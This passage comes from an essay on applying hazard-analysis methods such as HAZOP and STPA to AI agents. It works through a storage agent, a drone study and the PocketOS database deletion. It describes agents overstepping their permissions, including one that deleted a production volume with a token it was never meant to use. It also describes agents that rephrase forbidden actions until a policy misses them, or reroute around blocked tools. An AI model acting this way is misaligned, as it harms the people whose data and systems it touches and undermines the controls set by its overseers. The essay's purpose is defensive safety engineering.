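Developers can work around this by stating the intent for the agent's tools and permissions. They can require that an email leave out a medical appointment without knowing why the model wrote the email. Doshi and colleagues sort such requirements into four lists. The examples here are invented and concern the agent that has to cut a company's storage bill.

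| List | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Actions the agent may never take | Deleting a file that the legal department has marked |
| Mustlist | Actions the agent has to take | Recording the old location of every file it moves |
| Allowlist | Actions that need no approval | Compressing logs |
| Confirmation | Actions that need a person's approval | Changing the storage plan |

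A permission specifies less than a design intent, though. The reactor's cooling pipe had a stated flow, temperature and period of operation, so the guide word MORE had a definite meaning. A permission to message the staff doesn't specify how many messages are too many. An agent could comply with all four lists and still pester people until they deleted useful files.

A plant also stays roughly the same between studies, while an agent's behaviour can change whenever someone installs a new model or edits the prompt. Carlucci and colleagues describe a "model swap discontinuity", in which a new model behaves differently overnight while the company's monitors still fit the old one. When a plant changes, engineers study the change with a drawing that shows the new pipe, but a new model comes with nothing comparable. The company can at least sort the rows of its worksheet by whether they depend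 on the model. If the storage system refuses to move open files, that safeguard holds whichever model runs the agent. A row about how often the agent sends reminders describes the agent's behaviour, so someone has to test it again when the model changes.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes large generative models as also unstable, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. HAZOP depends on stability. A team considers MORE flow once, rather than separately at 21, 22 and 23 cubic metres an hour, because it expects similar values to have similar effects. If two prompts that differ by one word can lead to different plans, each row of the worksheet covers far fewer cases.

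The agent's actions may be open-ended as well. A team can study the commands of nine narrow tools one by one, but it can't list everything an agent might do with a single tool that runs any program. Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, now offers agents a server with a fixed set of tools, which makes such a study possible. Agents have still done damage with ordinary calendar and file tools, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

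### A policy that nobody can read

STPA has an advantage here because it can identify hazards that arise without any part failing. Analysts can judge a command dangerous without knowing how the controller came to give it. Explaining why the agent might give that command is much harder when its reasoning is hidden in a neural network.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to a simulated delivery drone that a single network controlled from take-off to landing. They couldn't divide the network into parts, so they divided the mission into phases. For the obstacle-avoidance phase, they listed unsafe commands under STPA's four forms, such as swerving too late or not swerving far enough. They then flew the drone past a simulated tree in different winds.

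| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Even with no wind, when every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres its operating rules allowed. The success rate alone would not have revealed this. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, in conditions close to those of its training. That limit seems generous. If the 95% success rate comes from 20 flights, as in the tests they describe most fully, a drone that failed a fifth of the time would have about a 7% chance of doing at least as well.

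They also had to change the step in which analysts explain an unsafe command. They looked for conditions that correlated with failures in the test flights instead of reasoning from a control diagram, and they acknowledge that they still understand little about what causes the network's decisions. The hazard analysis helped them choose what to test, but most of their findings came from the tests themselves.

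Like AI agents, people are opaque, yet safety engineers have studied human work for decades. Bellay and colleagues propose treating agents as fallible operators, designing the surrounding system to tolerate their errors as well as trying to improve the agents. They take twelve common causes of human error and suggest a counterpart for each in AI agents. For example, fatigue corresponds to a task with more context than the model can process, and complacency to relying on what the model learned in training when newer information is available.

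The analogy somewhat supports using a procedure HAZOP on an agent, but Suokas and Pyy found that hazard studies handle people less well than equipment. Agents also have weaknesses that operators mostly lack. An agent reads its own recent output, and Bellay and colleagues warn that it may correctly reject a forbidden action, then repeatedly rephrase it until one version gets past the policy.

The conditions for a hazard study hold fairly well for an agent with one task, a fixed set of tools, and permissions enforced outside the model, but poorly for a general-purpose agent with a command line.

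### When one route closes

The central objection to carrying the methods over is that an agent, unlike water stopped by a non-return valve, might look for another route. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent that finds a tool unavailable may complete the task in a less protected way because it works toward a goal and doesn't follow fixed steps.

A small example shows how much this could matter. A plant has 20 causes of harm, all equally frequent. A hazard study finds 16 of them, engineers block those 16, and 80% of the harm disappears. Now take an agent with 25 routes to its goal, of which 20 are harmful and 5 are harmless. The agent takes whichever open route pays most, and harmful and harmless routes are mixed at random in the ranking. At first it takes a harmful one 20 times in 25, or 80% of the time. After developers block 16 of the harmful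 routes, the figure is

$$\frac{4}{4 + 5} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 44\%.$$

Both studies were equally complete, but the plant lost 80% of its harm and the agent only 44%.

Ranking the routes at random probably makes the study's results look better than they should, because many harmful routes are shortcuts. For example, killing someone else's program frees a graphics processor faster than waiting for it to finish. If the agent ranks every harmful route above every harmless one, it will keep taking harmful routes until developers have blocked all 20.

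| Harmful routes or causes blocked | Harm left in the plant | Agent does harm, random ranking | Agent does harm, short cuts pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 16 | 20% | 44% | 100% |
| 19 | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The row for 10 matters most because the older methods find roughly half of accident causes. Finding half helps a lot in a plant, where an accident usually needs several causes together (an AND gate), so removing one may be enough to prevent it. It helps less with an agent, whose alternative routes meet at an OR gate, so any one route left open is enough.

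Risk analysts have debated the same question about terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to applying methods designed for engineered systems to people who investigate their options before acting. In their example, an attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect against one plan, reducing deaths from it to 100,000, or against both, reducing deaths from either to 200,000.

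Plan B looks like the one to defend. If the attacker simply picks the likelier plan, defending B leaves 60,000 expected deaths and defending both leaves 120,000. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Defending only B then leaves

$$0.6 \times 100{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 180{,}000$$

expected deaths, while defending both leaves

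$$(0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3) \times 200{,}000 = 144{,}000.$$

The better defence has become the worse one, although nobody's estimate of either plan was wrong.

The example depends on the attacker learning something after the defender has chosen, not on malice, so it also applies to an agent trying to cut a storage bill. The agent isn't an enemy and doesn't read the company's hazard study, but it learns something after the defender has chosen every time it lists the files. Brown and Cox criticize estimates of probability rather than lists of hazards, so a list can still be useful. Their objection may still apply to a team that blocks only the hazards it rated as likely, because that team is relying on such estimates.

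### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave this problem its usual name, "nearest unblocked strategy", in an Arbital article of that title. If an agent's best plan is $X$, and its designers add a penalty meant to cover $X$, its next choice may be the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. In Yudkowsky's story, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They penalize heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, so it starts designing a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer the heroin. After each correction, it behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of more options.

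Yudkowsky expects this under three conditions:

- The agent chooses actions by searching for ones that lead to its goal.
- The world is too complicated for anyone to describe all the plans similar to the forbidden one.
- The designers have not been able to specify fully what they value.

Noughts and crosses fails the condition about complexity. Designers can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job.

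An agent with a few narrow tools has fewer possible actions than one with a command line, so restricting the tools should weaken the problem. Arbital recommends going further and limiting an agent to kinds of action that people have approved in advance. A storage agent that is only allowed to compress logs has no easy way to delete a contract, but compression alone may not be enough to cut the bill by 30%.

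The agent may also search less hard for another route to its goal than this account implies. When Anthropic replayed a break-in by Claude Mythos 5 and told the model that its target was real, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. That much rerouting is worrying, but it was far from universal. Similarly, criminologists have found that making one crime harder usually doesn't just move offenders on to another.

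Better knowledge of what people value might help too. A language model has been trained on enough text to infer that cocaine is objectionable for much the same reasons as heroin. But the agents in ClashBench showed that this knowledge isn't sufficient.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agrees with it but doubts that anyone will build a system to maximize one thing and rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because such a design looks doomed from the start. Senczyszyn and colleagues did something close to this when they added a penalty for flying too near obstacles. Their penalty may be harmless, because there are few ways to fly too near an obstacle without triggering it.

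Blocking harmful routes also reduces harm more when the agent has many harmless ones. If the agent in the example had 100 harmless routes instead of 5, blocking 16 of the 20 harmful routes would cut its rate of harm from 17% to 4%, almost as large a reduction as in the plant. A team that wants an agent to stop deleting backups should therefore also look for harmless ways for the agent to reach the target, and make them easy.

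### Making a route harmless

Developers can also leave a route open and remove the harm at the end of it. Suppose 15 of the agent's 20 harmful routes end in a permanent deletion. Blocking all 15 leaves 5 harmful and 5 harmless routes, so the agent still does harm half the time. If the storage system instead keeps every deleted file for 90 days, and people notice any mistake in time, all 25 routes stay open but only 5 are harmful, so the rate of harm falls from 80% to 20%.

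That is a 75% reduction, the same as a plant would get from removing 15 of its 20 causes. The reduction is also 75% if the short cuts earn more reward, because the rate then falls from 100% to 25%. The agent keeps its preferred route and has no incentive to look for another. The team has to list only the deletion that the 15 routes share, not the routes themselves.

All this assumes that the agent is rewarded just as much for the harmless version, which is why the company had to count the cost of the holding area as already saved. Some harmful actions also have no harmless version. For example, nobody can take back an email that disclosed a medical appointment to colleagues.

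### From findings to constraints

One objection to the premise about turning findings into constraints is that a written rule may not constrain the agent. PocketOS's agent deleted the storage volume even though, according to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the interfaces an agent uses have to enforce the limits.

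An outside program like the one Doshi and colleagues propose resolves the objection for rules that a program can check, such as a rule that depends on whether a file carries a legal mark. It doesn't help with a rule like "don't annoy the staff".

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried to build their findings into the agent through retraining. Besides the penalty for flying too close, they added training stages in steadily stronger wind, each lasting three million steps. They did not publish the results of the retraining, so it is unknown whether the drone improved. Their other response was to limit where the drone may fly, which requires no retraining and is closer to how a chemical plant uses an operating range.

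### One incident, worked backwards

The loss of PocketOS's database is a reasonable retrospective test because both the customer and the hosting company have described it. The agent was working in a staging environment when it ran into a login problem and used a token meant for web domains to delete the volume. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. The table applies prompts from HAZOP and STPA to the arrangements in place before the accident.

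| Part under study | Prompt | Question | What the team had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work in staging | OTHER THAN (HAZOP) | What else might the agent do if it can't log in? | Agents sometimes delete whatever seems to be in the way |
| Token for web domains | AS WELL AS (HAZOP) | What else does the token allow? | The token was within the agent's reach and opened the whole account |
| Backups | NO (HAZOP) | What if there is no backup when someone needs it? | Deleting a volume also deletes its backups |
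| Command to delete a volume | Given in an unsafe context (STPA) | What if the volume holds customers' data? | The agent was able to give this command |
| Agent's process model | Wrong belief (STPA) | Could the agent think that a deletion affects only staging? | Deleting a volume could reach beyond staging |

The team had the best chance of catching the problem with the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Anyone who wrote "backups" in the safeguards column and then checked could have found this out. A nightly copy kept elsewhere would have limited the loss to a day of data, though it would not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS at first had to restore from a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups off site, so a team working from the documentation would have somewhat overestimated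 the damage.

The token was much harder to assess correctly because nobody at PocketOS knew how much it could do. Crane says every token had full power, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Either way, somebody would have had to test the token. A company with 30 tokens would need five hours to test them all at ten minutes each.

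STPA's row describes this accident more neatly, but the analysts could write it only if their control diagram had a line from the agent to the volume. As far as PocketOS knew, the agent had no connection to the volume, so both methods lacked a fact they needed.

Hindsight makes the table look better than it should. The token has its own row because a token caused the loss, but beforehand it was one item in one unrelated file. The guide word OTHER THAN can lead to almost any event, so the fact that it leads to this one is weak evidence that the method works. A study done in advance might have had several hundred rows, and the team would have needed a reason to spend five hours on tokens. However, Replit's agent had deleted a live database nine months earlier, so a team in April 2026 only had to work out how such a loss could happen at PocketOS.

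The incident also involved rerouting, since the agent looked for a token after its ordinary way of working failed. A token with narrower permissions would have closed that route, and the agent might then have stopped or looked for another route. The delay that Railway has since added to deletions would have protected the data whichever token the agent found.

### What a list and a penalty each miss

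A hazard list contains only the changes that people think matter, so it doesn't protect against any they overlooked. An impact penalty also covers changes that nobody listed, but it penalizes the intended changes along with the harmful ones. Suppose the storage agent deletes 2,000 duplicates, as the company wants, but also deletes one contract record. A penalty that counts deleted files would add 2,000 for the useful deletions and 1 for the harmful one. A rule against deleting contract records would prevent the harmful deletion, but only if someone had thought to write it.

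These weaknesses differ enough that the two approaches might work better together. Designers could, for example, use the list to choose the auxiliary goals for attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve goals unrelated to its task. The method's inventors could use random goals in small worlds. But in a company with 4,000 files, five goals that each involved opening one random file would have about a one in 800 chance of including a particular contract record. A worksheet row about contract records would supply a goal that is certain to include it.

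The random goals should stay in the penalty, because they cover a little of what the team missed. Lindner and colleagues give a general form for such penalties in which every goal has its own weight, so developers could give more weight to the goals from the list. However, an agent will still accept a penalty if doing so saves enough money, so rows about intolerable losses should become constraints.

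Designers could also use the list and the penalty together to decide when the agent asks a person. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could signal that the designer should give feedback, instead of reducing the reward. On its own, this might produce too many questions. Doshi and colleagues point out that people get used to confirmation requests and tire of them when they receive too many. If 200 of the storage agent's planned changes in a month had a high penalty, and the hazard study had already settled whether 150 of them were acceptable, the staff would have 50 questions to answer. They could add each answer to the worksheet as a new row.

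Researchers have tried some of these combinations, or parts of them.

| Combination | Tried by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard study, then rules about tools | Doshi and colleagues | The rules work in a formal model; no trial on a working agent |
| Hazard study, then reward penalties and extra training | Senczyszyn and colleagues | A simulated drone; no published results after retraining |
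| List of features, then questions to the user | Zhang and colleagues | Works in simulation, but the list did not come from a hazard study |
| Impact-style penalty based on overseers' scores | Overman and Bayati | Keeps the average rate of harm near a target; no hazard list |
| Hazard study, then auxiliary goals | Apparently nobody | – |
| Hazard study and impact penalty, then questions to people | Apparently nobody | – |

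Lindner and colleagues mention another source for such a list, a method Shah and colleagues developed for inferring what people care about from the current state of the world. The method assumes that people have already arranged things to suit themselves. If a vase is intact in the middle of a busy room, for example, people have probably been walking around it. The method might identify things that a hazard team takes for granted, but it would probably misjudge the value of a backup that nobody has opened for a year.

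A team could also do a hazard study of the penalty itself. The penalty's designer can write down its design intent, which is to discourage the agent from changing things its task doesn't require. Applying the guide word MORE to this intent gives a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing. REVERSE gives offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work, and AS WELL AS gives interference with other people's changes. Researchers had already described all three problems, so the exercise doesn't show that a team using guide words would have found them first.
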